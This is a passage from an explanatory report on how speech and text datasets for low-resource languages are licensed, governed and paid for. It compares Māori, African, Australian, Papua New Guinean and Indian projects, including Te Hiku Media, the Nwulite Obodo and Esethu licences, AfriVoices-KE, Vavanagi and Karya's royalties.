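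- Ethics: the community's own view of harm and benefit should count at every stage, including for uses that nobody had thought of when the recordings were made.

A wage alone satisfies none of the CARE principles, which is why Lionbridge and Te Hiku could each miss the other's point. But the principles don't replace fair pay, since a community could keep full authority over its recordings while paying the speakers nothing.

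BIOSCI 738's *Respectful Handling of Data*, a set of university course notes, quotes a similar list of Māori principles. One is *manaakitanga*, which the list translates as reciprocity. It covers respect for people's dignity and their free, prior and informed consent, with stronger oversight where consent is vague. Reciprocity in this sense limits what data users may do as well as requiring them to give something in return.

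Principles like these don't bind a company that has never agreed to them, so several groups have tried to write them into licences.

### What the licences allow

Common Voice uses CC0, the public-domain dedication also used for the Puno Quechua recordings, so users don't even have to name the source. Privacy law may still protect speakers, but they have no say over ordinary commercial use, and a community that changes its mind can't recall copies already downloaded.

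*Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025), by two African legal scholars, argues that such terms are unfair even though they give everyone the same permission. A student in Nairobi and a multinational may both use the data, but only the multinational has the computers, engineers and customers to turn it into a product quickly. Open release may therefore help a foreign product reach the market before a local one. The argument is strongest for data with commercial value. If no company is interested in a language, open release may be the most likely way to get anything built for it.

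Under Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship, the recordings aren't public, and Te Hiku calls itself their guardian, not their owner. Its *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* offers access "as we deem fit" under Māori customs, and its *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers the online tools, makes access depend on whether the user's intentions fit Māori values. Users must stay within what the speakers consented to and pass any benefit back to Māori. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* adds that contributors keep ownership of what they gave and that the licence bans discrimination and surveillance.

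Te Hiku's own speech recogniser began with software that Mozilla had given away, so a critic could say that the station takes from the commons without giving back. Te Hiku answers that most Indigenous people lack the means to benefit from open resources, partly because of colonisation. That is a reasonable defence of treating Google and a Māori start-up differently, but it less clearly justifies keeping recordings from, say, a Samoan university with no more money than Te Hiku. In practice, Te Hiku has helped others in the Pacific. A Cook Islands researcher used its Māori data as a base for a recogniser that reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of new speech.

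The Nwulite Obodo licence, which Okorie, Omino and colleagues wrote for African datasets, is closer to an ordinary open licence. Users must credit the source and share modified versions on the same terms. *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026), a study commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, explains that any further obligation depends on the user's country. Before using the data, users in countries that the World Bank classes as high-income must provide a benefit specified by the dataset's provider, which can be money, computing time, training or a part in developing the system. Users in other countries owe nothing more.

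Accounts of the licence differ on whether it restricts commercial use. Tarkowski found no general restriction in the legal text. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, by CIPIT, the Kenyan research centre that helped draft the licence, describes limits on where commercial use is allowed and says that users in developing countries may share modified data only with one another. A company would be wise to ask the data provider which reading applies.

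*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), a project of the South African AI company Lelapa AI and the transcription firm Way With Words, introduces the Esethu licence. Researchers may use the data for free in non-commercial work. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee unless they are African entities. The partners may spend the proceeds only on making more community datasets in isiXhosa or another African language.

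Under this arrangement, the speakers who made the first dataset get nothing from later sales unless the project hires them again. The Indian platform Karya, by contrast, has promised royalties. It is also unclear who "the community" is. Rajab and colleagues write that native speakers keep ownership, but also that the dataset's curators remain its stewards, and the commercial agreement is between two organisations. Eight people recorded the data for what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate, but the arrangement gives these speakers no vote on who may buy the recordings.

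### One company, four sets of terms

Suppose a company in Germany wants to train a commercial speech recogniser for a telephone service and finds four suitable collections, one under each licence. It has rivals in China and Kenya.

| Licence | German company | Chinese company | Kenyan company |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC0 (Common Voice) | Download and train | Download and train | Download and train |
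| Kaitiakitanga | Ask Te Hiku, accept its limits and return benefits; Te Hiku may refuse | Same | Same |
| Nwulite Obodo | Contact the provider and deliver the specified benefit before use; credit and share alike | Credit and share alike | Credit and share alike |
| Esethu | Sign a commercial agreement and pay a fee | Sign and pay | Sign; no fee |

With CC0, the German company could start training the same afternoon. Te Hiku's terms are the least predictable because no list of steps guarantees permission. That is frustrating for a company planning a product, but discretion also lets a community refuse a use that the drafters didn't foresee.

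Tarkowski criticises the gap in the Nwulite Obodo licence that exempts China, home to some of the world's largest AI companies. The exemption depends on the World Bank's income groups, so a company's duties could change if the Bank reclassified China as high-income. Staff at Lelapa raised a related objection while the licence was being drafted. They wanted it to treat Africa separately from the rest of the world, as the Esethu licence does, because power is also unequal among poorer countries.

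A rule based on location gives companies a reason to arrange their paperwork to satisfy it. Under Esethu, a business is African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but Africans hold the largest share. On a plain reading, the German company could set up a subsidiary with headquarters in Nairobi and avoid the fee. The partners could refuse to sign, so the outcome would again depend on their judgement.

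The share-alike condition clearly covers an edited copy of the recordings, but it is a harder legal question whether it also covers a recogniser trained on them. If it does, the German company cannot keep its software private.

### Has anyone enforced a licence or been paid?

Okorie and Omino explain that a licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. If a country's law already allows developers to train software on published recordings, they don't need a licence, and the conditions in one lose much of their force. Collective claims have even less legal support. Kukutai writes that New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty and that its Privacy Act doesn't recognise the privacy of groups.

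Breaches would also be hard to detect. If the German company mixed ten hours of isiXhosa into thousands of hours of other speech, nobody could tell by using its telephone service. Protecting a dataset on a public website depends on people obeying the licence, or on someone catching them when they don't. Te Hiku's recordings are better protected because it holds the files. Developers must sign a contract to use its online tools, and they can then get transcripts from the recogniser without receiving the recordings used to train it.

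There are no reported cases of any of the three restrictive licences being enforced. In 2022, Pulitzer Center noted doubts about whether Te Hiku's licence was enforceable and reported that no other organisation had used it. However, Digital.govt.nz's undated page *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* names it, with Te Hiku's permission, as the default licence for cultural content made with a New Zealand government lab. In April 2026, Tarkowski treated enforcement of the Nwulite Obodo licence as an open question and counted one dataset under it, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. People who helped create that dataset chose the licence in workshops, which is some evidence that contributors want such terms once someone explains the options.

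Tarkowski missed at least one other dataset. Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) lists about 350 clips from radio stations in northern Uganda under the same licence. The clips are in English, with local languages to follow, so adoption is still very early.

There is no reported income from the licences either. Rajab and colleagues offer a projection instead, in which licence fees expand the isiXhosa dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume monthly income that starts at 1% of the cost of the original dataset and grows by 20% each quarter. On the simplest reading, the year's total would be:

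3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.728%) = 16.1% of the original cost

At the same cost per hour, that buys about 1.6 more hours, not 883. Even growth of 20% every month would pay for only about four. The larger figure would require assumptions the paper doesn't state, such as a huge drop in the cost of recording. Rajab and colleagues also describe the growth as about fiftyfold, but an increase from 10 to 893 hours is nearly ninetyfold. The projection therefore isn't a good reason to expect the model to support itself.

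Buyers would also have to want the data. Training on the isiXhosa recordings lowered an existing recogniser's word error rate from 35.6% to 31% at best, in a test with two speakers and 40 minutes of audio. That is a useful gain from so little speech, but a company might not pay much for the recordings, particularly if it can find others under CC0.

The licences may do more good by persuading people to share at all. Rajab and colleagues cite a Namibian project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations, then withheld them because no available licence would have benefited their creators. Under a restrictive licence, researchers could at least have used the sentences. But funders in Africa often require release under CC0, so a group that insists on other terms may lose its grant. Mozilla, long associated with CC0, has helped to develop the Nwulite Obodo licence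 and now hosts data under it.

So far, the return for Te Hiku has mainly been tools people can use. It has built a transcription service and a pronunciation app, and an education company, Afed Limited, has used its tools to help students practise speaking without embarrassment in front of a class. No one has measured how many people use these tools or whether they speak better te reo as a result. Jones and Mahelona accept that they'll eventually have to work with large technology companies to get te reo working on every phone, and their licence won't be seriously tested until they do.

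### A synthetic voice from one speaker

A newer Māori project needed far fewer people. Researchers at the University of Waikato have made a synthetic voice that reads text in the accent of the Waikato-Maniapoto region. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Maori led sovereign AI* (2026) reports that they recorded about ten hours of speech by one expert in the language. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), Telkom University's repost of a May 2026 IEEE Spectrum article, reports that the voice was made with under eight hours of good recordings, compared with the hundreds developers usually recommend.

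The researchers, Keegan and Eng, reduced the data they needed by giving the software pronunciation rules, so that it didn't have to learn them all from examples. They adapted a free set of Māori rules and tested three open-source systems. The best, Piper, can run on an ordinary computer without an internet connection, so a tribe could use the voice without sending anything to an outside company.

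Three tribes are to be guardians of the voice, and Keegan hopes that others will use the method to make voices in their own dialects. This answers part of Taiuru's objection that no one tribe can speak for the language, since each would be responsible only for its own way of speaking. The arrangement also gives tribes more complete control than large companies have offered. In *Maps has an authentic new voice in New Zealand*, Google makes the Māori Language Commission guardian of the word list behind its pronunciation of place names, and plans a wider group of custodians for the data later.

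Building a voice from one person's recordings raises a problem that recording 2,500 volunteers reading short sentences did not. Listeners may recognise the expert, and the software can make her say things she never said. Taiuru had already warned about recorded voices through the story of Māui, who trapped his aunt Hine-Roriki's voice in a calabash, used it to call up her wind, and refused to give it back when she asked. If the three tribes and the expert ever disagree about a use, their agreement will need to settle whose wishes come first. It would be best to decide this before release, because software that runs offline, like a published recording, is hard to recall.

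## How do partnerships and community-run projects pay and involve speakers?

Few communities have a radio station that can raise millions of dollars and guard its own archive, as Te Hiku Media did. Speakers who want a say in a language project more often join one started by a university, charity or company, or build something small themselves. Useful points of comparison are who set the goal, whom the project hired, what speakers earned, who holds the data and what resulted. A project can do well on one and badly on another.

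### Google and the University of Western Australia

Hutchinson and colleagues offer a partnership as an alternative to ordinary platform work. It aims to make automatic speech recognition work for Australian Aboriginal English. Google funds the project, chose its goal and will own any speech recogniser it builds from the recordings. The partner university will own the recordings and set the rules for their use.

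Indigenous people hold skilled jobs in the project as well as being recorded for it. All the research assistants doing fieldwork are Indigenous. Glenys Collard, a Nyungar woman and native speaker of Aboriginal English, is the senior assistant, helps lead the project and co-authored the paper. Three more Nyungar fieldworkers joined her, two of them on the recommendation of the university's School of Indigenous Studies. The team also hired Goorlil Consulting, an Indigenous-owned firm, to design the pictures that prompt people to talk.

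Speakers record at home, which the team thought would be more comfortable than visiting a campus or a corporate office. The project pays them through a process the team designed to be safe and convenient. The paper's main text gives no rate, so readers can't tell whether a speaker in Perth earns more or less per hour than someone recording for a commercial vendor.

The team changed how it collects speech because of local knowledge. Many Indigenous people find direct questions awkward or offensive, and some will answer "yes" to an outsider's question they haven't fully understood. That habit could spoil an interview or lead someone to sign a consent form without fully understanding it, so there is good reason to have Nyungar fieldworkers explain the project.

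In earlier research, Collard and the linguist Celeste Rodríguez Louro had used yarning, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling with no set questions. People told them about dispossession, trauma and suicide, and the university keeps those recordings closed. For this project, they chose picture prompts on general topics instead because Google would receive the results. Collard's team will also listen to the recordings and erase anything culturally unsafe before sharing them. These precautions protect speakers, but Google's involvement limits what they can talk about.

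An Indigenous Advisory Committee meets online every three months to hear about progress and give feedback. Rodríguez Louro's team approached the committee's members before the funding was secure. They include Clint Bracknell, a Nyungar professor, and Sharon Davis, an education leader from the Bardi and Kija peoples. The committee has discussed how to collect the recordings safely, how to share them and how to ensure that most of the assistants are Indigenous. Hutchinson and colleagues describe its role as guidance and critical feedback, and don't mention any power to stop the project.

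The university's researchers also negotiated a clause on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property, a term for Indigenous peoples' rights in their shared heritage. In the research agreement of November 2023, the two sides acknowledge that Australian protocols on such property "may be relevant" and promise to work together during the research to agree how far they should apply. The clause gives the university grounds to object, but it doesn't cover what happens if the two sides can't agree or what applies after the research ends.

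The team expects to make the recordings openly available, subject to further advice from the committee. If it does, other companies could train their own recognisers on them, and the university's ownership would matter less. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that the community did not start or drive the project, which limits self-determination. The closest relationships are with the university. Rodríguez Louro and Collard have been in daily contact since 2018, and Google looked for partners with existing ties because it thought this better than building its own.

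Speakers will have some influence over what counts as a transcription error. The usual word error rate would penalise software for writing "Cadigal" when the reference has "Gadigal", though both are accepted spellings of the same people's name. The team plans to interview community members about how faithful a transcript should be and to build a list of accepted spellings into the score. To draft its transcription rules, the team used more than 100 hours of YouTube videos in Aboriginal English. Despite the project's extensive consultation, it didn't ask the people who had made the videos how they felt about this.

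The 2025 paper describes an ongoing project. Its main text doesn't report the total hours recorded or an error rate, so it is evidence of how a company and a university can arrange such work, but not of how well the software serves speakers.

### Salaried local leads in Kenya

*Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora* (Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues, 2025) describes a year's work in Kenya on Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo, which the researchers chose because they were their home languages. The work had a grant from the Lacuna Fund, whose founders include the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charitable arm. About half a million people speak Kidaw'ida, and the researchers knew of no earlier language-technology project for it. They think a small community is less likely to include someone with the training to start one.

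The project hired 12 data collection leads, seven women and five men, on monthly salaries. The leads found contributors they knew to be fluent, supplied sentences themselves and corrected other people's spelling, grammar and translations. Contributors received what the researchers call small stipends for their time and knowledge. The paper doesn't give either amount.

A salary changes the lead's position more than a higher rate per sentence would, because it also pays for time spent explaining the task to a neighbour or repairing a poor translation. Workers on open marketplaces usually aren't paid for that time. The stipends may not have covered everyone else's time in the same way. The researchers found that people were excited about Kidaw'ida at first but often unwilling to continue, and concluded that future projects would need sustained contact and reasonable pay.

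Contributors wrote sentences or recorded conversations for others to transcribe, and then translated the text into Kiswahili. The project produced 30,000 sentences in each language. The team chose Common Voice to collect speech. Before speakers could record, the team had to translate more than 1,000 phrases from the website, which required new words for terms such as "database" and "speech recognition".

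By the time of the paper, 24 people had recorded 56 hours of Kidaw'ida, 41 had recorded 92 hours of Kalenjin and 44 had recorded 120 hours of Dholuo, an average of more than two hours per person in each language. Under the large Indian project's limit of 15 minutes per person, the 56 hours of Kidaw'ida would have required 224 people. Recruiting through acquaintances lets people work longer and get to know the project, but the software is trained on fewer voices.

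Both kinds of data are free to download, and the speech is under CC0. Mbogho and colleagues encourage developers to use the data, but they call licensing a major concern and want more legal specialists to help communities benefit from such data. The local leads played a large part in producing the recordings, but they and the speakers now have little control over them.

Three of the paper's five authors went on to work on AfriVoices-KE, the much larger Kenyan speech project, which gave the work some continuity. That project included Dholuo and Kalenjin but not Kidaw'ida, partly because the aim was to reach as many speakers as possible. A lasting relationship with Kidaw'ida speakers depended on whether someone would fund a second project.

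### Town donors and village translators

About 10,000 people in Papua New Guinea speak Hula. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes a translation project that some of them started in a WhatsApp group. Members of the community's language group were discussing a long-running effort to translate the Bible and wondered whether AI could speed it up. They realised they would first need a collection of Hula text. A member who had a technical background but was not a web developer used AI coding tools to build a website, also called Vavanagi. The technology has cost less than $20 in total, including the web address.

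Anyone in the language group can translate short English sentences into Hula, and the group's administrators review the translations. If a reviewer sees a problem, they leave a comment, and the translator or someone else submits a better version. This is kinder than an outright rejection on Mechanical Turk. It seems to suit the task, since reviewers approved 91% of the sentences on the first translation and another 8% on the second.

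Hula speakers in towns often use the language less in daily life but have more money to spare, so they fund the rewards by putting between 10 and 100 kina into a prize pool for the villagers who do most of the translating. The current reward is 0.10 kina per sentence, a little over two US cents. At that rate, all 12,124 sentence pairs collected so far would have cost about 1,212 kina, an average of just under 16 kina for each of the 77 translators.

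Someone who translates a sentence a minute would earn only 6 kina an hour, and someone who pauses to think of the right word would earn less. The Kenyan speech project paid about 8 US cents per sentence, more than three times as much, though prices and sentence lengths differ. Villagers presumably translate for other reasons as well, such as attachment to the language or a place on the site's leaderboard. The low rate is easier to defend than it would be if a company paid it, because the donors aren't buying the text for a product they will sell.

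The money also connects people who would otherwise have little part in each other's use of the language. Donors in town help keep Hula in use, and villagers receive something for knowledge the donors may be losing. This is close to the continuing exchange that critics of platforms call reciprocity, though it is between two groups of Hula speakers, with no outside requester.

Translators finished the first 2,000 sentences in two weeks and a later batch of 1,500 in three days. But elders who are less used to writing Hula can't easily take part, because the site still requires text. Its builders have added voice recording and plan to let elders answer aloud while younger people transcribe. So far, the community has a collection of text but no translation tool. The builders plan to develop a translation system and then speech recognition, which people could use when buying and selling at the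 market.

Olewale and colleagues propose a five-level scale for comparing projects like this one. At Level 1, outsiders consult the community. At Level 2, members contribute data or feedback, and at Level 3 they run the daily work, but outsiders still design the project. At Level 4, outsiders start the project, but the community's priorities substantially reshape it. At Level 5, the community starts the project, designs and runs it, and governs the data. Olewale and colleagues place Vavanagi at Level 5 and believe it is the first project led by a language community this small.

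They were rating their own work, but the description supports a high score. The idea came from the WhatsApp group, and the score would be lower if outside researchers had chosen the goal. The Aboriginal English project would fall around Level 3 or 4, since Indigenous staff run much of the daily work and have changed its methods but couldn't change Google's goal. Mbogho's project is harder to place because the scale has no rule for whether its researchers count as insiders. They spoke the languages they were collecting, but they worked for universities and had an international grant.

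The scale also leaves out pay, which is reasonable in a measure of control. But a project could reach Level 5 without paying its translators, so a high level doesn't necessarily mean that speakers got a good deal overall.

### African Next Voices

In larger projects, speakers usually deal with a local organisation rather than the funder. The biggest is probably African Next Voices, which the Gates Foundation supports. *Omnilingual ASR* lists the project's leaders as Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria in South Africa and Data Science Nigeria. The project's target is more than 9,000 hours in 18 languages, according to Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues (2025) in *Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*. An article by the project's leaders, reposted by NTU (2025), a university in Singapore, includes Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin among the languages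 in the Nigerian part.

The Kenyan part, AfriVoices-KE, has published the most detailed pay rates. Besides the $16 per validated hour for speakers, *AfriVoices-KE* lists 5,000 shillings ($38) an hour for transcribers and 3,500 shillings ($27) an hour for transcript reviewers. Recruitment coordinators for Maasai and Somali received 700 shillings for each person who completed an hour of validated speech. This gave coordinators a reason to help people finish, and perhaps also to pressure them.

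Most speakers earned little in total. The project collected 3,005 hours from 4,677 people, an average of about 39 minutes each, or roughly $10 per person at the published rate. The list of rates doesn't show whether people who stopped before completing an hour were paid in proportion. For the speakers, the work was closer to a single casual job than a continuing partnership, even though respected local people had invited them and the project ran WhatsApp groups to support them.

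*AfriVoices-KE* specifies that reviewers were paid per hour of review, but doesn't specify whether the transcribers' rate of $38 an hour was for work or audio. In the Malian part of African Next Voices, Diarra's team found that people needed about 17 hours to correct the draft transcripts for one hour of speech in Bambara. If the Kenyan transcribers worked at the same pace and were paid per hour of audio, they earned a little over $2 for each hour of work. If the rate was for an hour of work, theirs was among the best-paid jobs in any of these projects.

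Paying people required personal information that a volunteer project wouldn't need, so paid work may require more trust from someone who would rather donate their voice anonymously. Many Kenyan participants were uneasy about giving their identity numbers and phone numbers, doubted the project's intentions, or expected cash as soon as they finished recording. In South Africa, the project checked applicants' identity documents and faces to reduce fraud. Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) report in *Swivuriso* that the project kept such details separate from the recordings.

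The South African team collected about 3,000 hours in seven languages. For each language, it hired a lead and usually three assistants, who wrote at least 2,000 prompts in their own language rather than translating them from English. They learned to add "and why?" to questions like "What is your favourite fruit?", which would otherwise get one-word answers. Speakers could record for no more than 20 minutes at a time, to protect their voices. Pay differed between languages to reflect what the team calls "specific engagement needs", but Marivate and colleagues give no amounts. Paying more for a language with few speakers might be sensible, but a Zulu speaker could fairly object to being paid less for the same work.

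The Kenyan and South African recordings carry a CC BY licence, which allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user credits the source. The Kenyan team added a statement against harmful uses such as surveillance, and the South African team added one against harmful uses such as voice cloning. It isn't clear how much legal force these statements have when the licence is so broad.

Marivate and colleagues say they chose CC BY out of a desire for openness, but they also write that standard open licences can weaken a community's control over its material, and they point to the Nwulite Obodo and Esethu licences as better models. They were well placed to use one of these, because Chijioke Okorie, a co-author, helped to write the Nwulite Obodo licence, and Vukosi Marivate co-founded the company behind Esethu. Other projects are unlikely to adopt these licences soon if people who helped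 to create them don't use them for their own largest dataset.

The Malian part shows one way speakers can benefit without a special licence. RobotsMali, a laboratory in Bamako, collected 612 hours of Bambara from 512 people with the help of trained facilitators. Diarra and colleagues used some of it to improve a speech recogniser small enough to run on a cheap phone without an internet connection. The laboratory had already put an earlier version in an app that helps people learn to read Bambara. Their paper gives no rate of pay, so it is better evidence that the product is useful than that the work was fair.

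### WAXAL and TWB Voice

Ownership terms are stronger in Google's WAXAL project, where the partners kept full ownership of the data. Five African organisations, including Makerere University and the University of Ghana, led the collection from 2021 to 2024, while Google provided technical support and guidance. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 14,100 hours of speech in 19 African languages, about 2,340 of them transcribed by people, plus studio recordings for synthetic voices.

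Diack and colleagues call this a "community-owned partnership model", but they use "community" loosely. The owners are universities and other organisations, and a Ugandan farmer who described a picture for Makerere has no obvious say in what the university does. Ownership also gives the partners less control than it seems to, because the data is public under CC BY. They can build on the data and keep the skills they gained, but they can't charge a company that follows the licence or stop it from using the data.

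This matters most for the 103 people who recorded in a studio, because anyone may make and sell a synthetic voice from their recordings. They consented to release under a permissive licence, and Diack and colleagues judge that the technology's benefit outweighs the unforeseen risks. The Waikato researchers, by contrast, planned for three tribes to act as guardians of a voice made from one expert's speech.

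WAXAL's local transcribers earned "well above the local hourly average", but the paper doesn't give the rate, and readers can't check whether it covered all the time the work took. The main text also doesn't mention what the 5,021 speakers in the transcribed part received. A project of this size, with Google's resources, could easily publish a table like the Kenyan one.

TWB Voice is owned by a charity, CLEAR Global. *Collecting voice data for low-resource languages* explains that people join the charity's online community and then record for whichever projects are active. They can earn points that lead to certificates and, eventually, some money. CLEAR Global also collects data for partner organisations, so it may not own every dataset.

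In *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), a guest article on ICTworks, CLEAR Global argues that speakers should take part at every stage, from choosing what to collect to deciding how developers train and use the software. Asking them to approve decisions already taken is not enough, it says. The article doesn't report whether TWB Voice meets this standard. The Nigerian pilot gave local language leads more weight in checking recordings, which is a real responsibility but much less than a say in how developers use the software.

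The table compares the projects on four of the points.

| Project | Who set the goal | What speakers or translators received | Who holds the data | What it had delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal English | Google | Pay, rate not given in main text | University of Western Australia | Project design and draft transcription rules |
| Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo | Researchers who speak the languages | Small stipends | Public; speech under CC0 | 30,000 sentences and 56–120 hours per language |
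| Vavanagi | Hula community | 0.10 kina per sentence | Hula community | 12,124 sentence pairs |
| AfriVoices-KE | Kenyan research team | $16 per validated hour | Public under CC BY | 3,005 hours |
| Swivuriso | South African research team | Pay varied by language | Public under CC BY | About 3,000 hours |
| WAXAL | Google and African partners | Not given in main text | Partners own it; public under CC BY | More than 14,100 hours, mostly untranscribed |
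| TWB Voice | CLEAR Global and partners | Points, certificates and some money | CLEAR Global owns the platform | About 15–58 hours in each of three languages |

Only AfriVoices-KE and Vavanagi report a pay rate that speakers or translators could compare with other work. Vavanagi gives its community the most control and offers a few kina. AfriVoices-KE pays far more but releases the recordings to everyone. The two projects are very different, so comparing them doesn't show that closer involvement brings higher pay.

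### Authorship in place of money

Masakhane, the online network for African language technology, has sometimes rewarded people with authorship. For one dataset, members labelled names of people, places and organisations, as well as dates, in about 30,000 news sentences in ten languages. Mbogho and colleagues report that the project listed these volunteers as co-authors of the research paper instead of paying them. They consider this a viable alternative to crowdsourcing, because members of such a network are already motivated and know the subject.

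Authorship can be worth more than a small fee to a student who hopes to become a researcher, because it is a lasting public record that may help them win a scholarship or a job. It also credits the people who did the labelling, who are rarely named in platform work. A co-author can read the paper before publication and object if it misdescribes the language.

But authorship doesn't provide an income, and a farmer or a retired teacher may have no use for a publication on a CV. If a project offers nothing else, it will tend to attract people who already have an income and some connection to a university, and they are often the people who find it easiest to join.

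A project can offer both pay and authorship. Collard is an employee and a co-author of the Aboriginal English paper, and her authorship recognises expertise that a university might otherwise overlook because she didn't gain it through an academic career. Money is the more suitable reward for the speakers who record at home, because a short recording wouldn't normally count as writing a paper and naming them as authors could expose their identity.

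### When contributors don't get credit

Some people who make language datasets feel used in partnerships. Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad (2024), in *Building Better*, surveyed people who work on languages with little or moderate technological support. They advertised the survey between June and October 2024 on social media, mailing lists and research communities' Slack channels, and by direct email. They received 81 responses from people working on more than 70 languages.

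The survey's main question on this subject was "If you were involved in previous projects, did you often get credit for it?" People could choose "always", "often", "sometimes", "rarely" or "never", or write their own answer. More than 67% reported going without proper credit at least once, which is about 55 people if everyone answered.

The 67% would include someone who had received credit for nine projects out of ten as well as someone who had never received any. The question also didn't define credit. Ousidhoum and colleagues give payment and authorship as examples in their paper, but a respondent might have been thinking of a missing name on a website. The result therefore doesn't mean that 67% worked without pay, or that most projects treat people badly.

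One optional question was how often people who had collected or labelled data were offered authorship. Another was what had motivated them in projects that gave them neither money nor authorship. The suggested answers included being part of a community, getting access to data or computing power, and being acknowledged in the paper or on the project's website. Those who were "simply acknowledged" were also asked how long the work had taken. They could choose from options between two hours or less and a week, or write their own answer.

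In written comments, some junior researchers said they had heard that joining an online community to build datasets was prestigious and would look good on a CV. Others described an offer of company merchandise for months of work. Some project leaders had suggested that helping speakers of the language should be reward enough. Respondents also complained that better-known researchers had taken first authorship on papers to which they had contributed little or nothing. Ousidhoum and colleagues found such practices in projects run by small groups as well as by large technology companies.

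In a survey by Ousidhoum and colleagues, 40% of respondents who had spent between a day and more than a month labelling data reported negative experiences. These questions were optional, so the figure may describe only a small number of people. People with a grievance also had more reason to answer, and the researchers acknowledge the risk of selection bias. They kept the projects' names private, which protected respondents but means readers cannot link a complaint to Masakhane or any other network.

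Most respondents came from research, and 88% had worked on academic projects at least some of the time, so their complaints about authorship are weak evidence about the experience of a Maasai speaker paid to describe photographs. The survey also had no comparison group of people who had worked only on Mechanical Turk, so it can't show whether participatory projects are better or worse than platforms. It is good evidence, though, that a project can exploit people it calls partners.

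Marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk have too few speakers of many languages, so researchers turn to friends and online communities. On Mechanical Turk, workers could at least see the reward before starting, and requesters could build training and tests into the task. Community projects are more informal. Researchers can ask for help more easily where people trust one another, but that trust also makes it harder for a junior member to ask about money or leave halfway through. Refusing can also feel like letting down one's own people when the work is meant to save their language.

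Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend legally binding contracts and proper pay for data work, and think papers should include evidence that the people who labelled the data were paid. They also recommend setting authorship rules before work begins and telling contributors how they could become co-authors, such as by helping to design the task or analysing errors in their own language. These steps would let contributors know what a project was offering in time to turn it down, but they wouldn't give a community control of its recordings.

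## What does Karya show about paying low-income speakers?

Karya, a nonprofit based in Bengaluru, India, collects much of its speech data through ordinary microtasks on workers' phones. Unlike most platforms, it has advertised a minimum wage of about $5 an hour and says it will pay workers again whenever it resells their recordings. Economists have also run a large randomised trial on its app, while none of the partnerships or community projects has had one.

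### Phone tasks and local charities

Manu Chopra and Vivek Seshadri spent four years developing the idea for Karya at Microsoft Research before launching it with Safiya Husain in 2021. On an early field visit, Chopra met men in Mumbai who earned 30 rupees an hour, just under 40 cents, for annotating images. He told TIME in 2023 that the market rate for the data was at least ten times what they earned. Karya also sells data at the market rate, but aims to pass on whatever is left after its costs to poor people in rural India.

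At first, anyone could join Karya, and the first hundred people to sign up were all men from a dominant caste. Karya then asked local charities to give access codes to people who met its income and diversity requirements. By 2023, its network included more than 200 of these charities. This approach helps correct for the tendency of open platforms to attract people who are already well connected. But it also lets the charities control who gets access, so a poor family that has no contact with one may never hear about the work.

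People who join see the available tasks in a layout similar to WhatsApp's, according to DRK Foundation, which funds Karya. In the two Karnataka villages that TIME visited, the task was to read aloud Kannada sentences about tuberculosis. An Indian health charity wanted software that could answer callers' questions about the disease, and it needed recordings in ten dialects.

One of the readers, a 30-year-old teacher named Chandrika, received 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours' work. She keeps roughly the same amount from a month of teaching, after paying for the three buses she takes to the school. Karya also owed her a 50% bonus if checkers found her clips accurate. Kanakaraj, a student who sometimes worked in the fields for 350 rupees a day, could earn more than that in an hour on the app. He suspected a scam at first, because fraudulent text messages had cost people in his village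 a lot of money.

But the work soon ran out. Every worker TIME interviewed had finished all 1,287 tasks available on the project, which took about six hours and paid just under $50 with the bonus. Karya tells new workers that this isn't a permanent job, and in 2023 it limited each person to $1,500 in total so that others could have a turn. None of its 30,000 workers had reached the limit. Chopra said he could easily find more workers but was short of paying clients.

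Some people have since earned much more. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* profiles Achat Wangsu, a student and data validator in Arunachal Pradesh who had made $3,000, which suggests that the old limit no longer applies to everyone. He went from village to village teaching people to use the app and checking their work. Another validator, Binita Bhuyan in Assam, had made $1,500. Someone who only reads sentences aloud probably can't expect as much, because each project needs only so much speech from any one person.

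Grants also helped make the high wage possible. In 2023, they paid the salaries of all 24 full-time staff, so clients' money didn't have to. TIME warned that the model could collapse if the grants stopped, and noted that Sama had begun as a nonprofit with similar aims before becoming a business. Subhashree Dutta, whose organisation had given Karya a small grant, thought Karya hadn't yet faced much pressure to choose between profit and its mission. Karya guards against that pressure through its legal structure, which requires its commercial arm in India to donate any profit to its nonprofit arm, so the founders gain nothing by cutting wages to win a contract.

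Karya has also written a code of conduct with the Aapti Institute, covering fair pay, informed consent and the handling of complaints. A working complaints process would be an advance on Mechanical Turk. However, Karya's report for 2025 describes these as principles Karya aspires to, and gives neither the number of complaints nor their outcomes.

### What the royalties have come to

Karya promises to divide all the revenue from reselling a dataset among the people who made it, in proportion to the hours they worked. Chopra told TIME that by mid-2023 it had paid $116,000 in royalties to around 4,000 workers, an average of $29 each. Karya's wages at the time came to nearly $800,000 for some 30,000 people, or about $27 each, so the average royalty about equaled the average worker's wages.

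This is better than the record of the restrictive licences, which have no reported income. But only about 13% of Karya's workers had received a royalty, and TIME didn't meet any of the workers who had. Chopra explained that the villagers had only just started, and that Karya had only recently collected enough data to interest buyers.

The $116,000 figure is also more than three years old. Karya's report for 2025 and its totals for July 2026 both give a figure for wages but not for royalties, so nobody outside Karya can tell whether the royalty payments have continued or grown.

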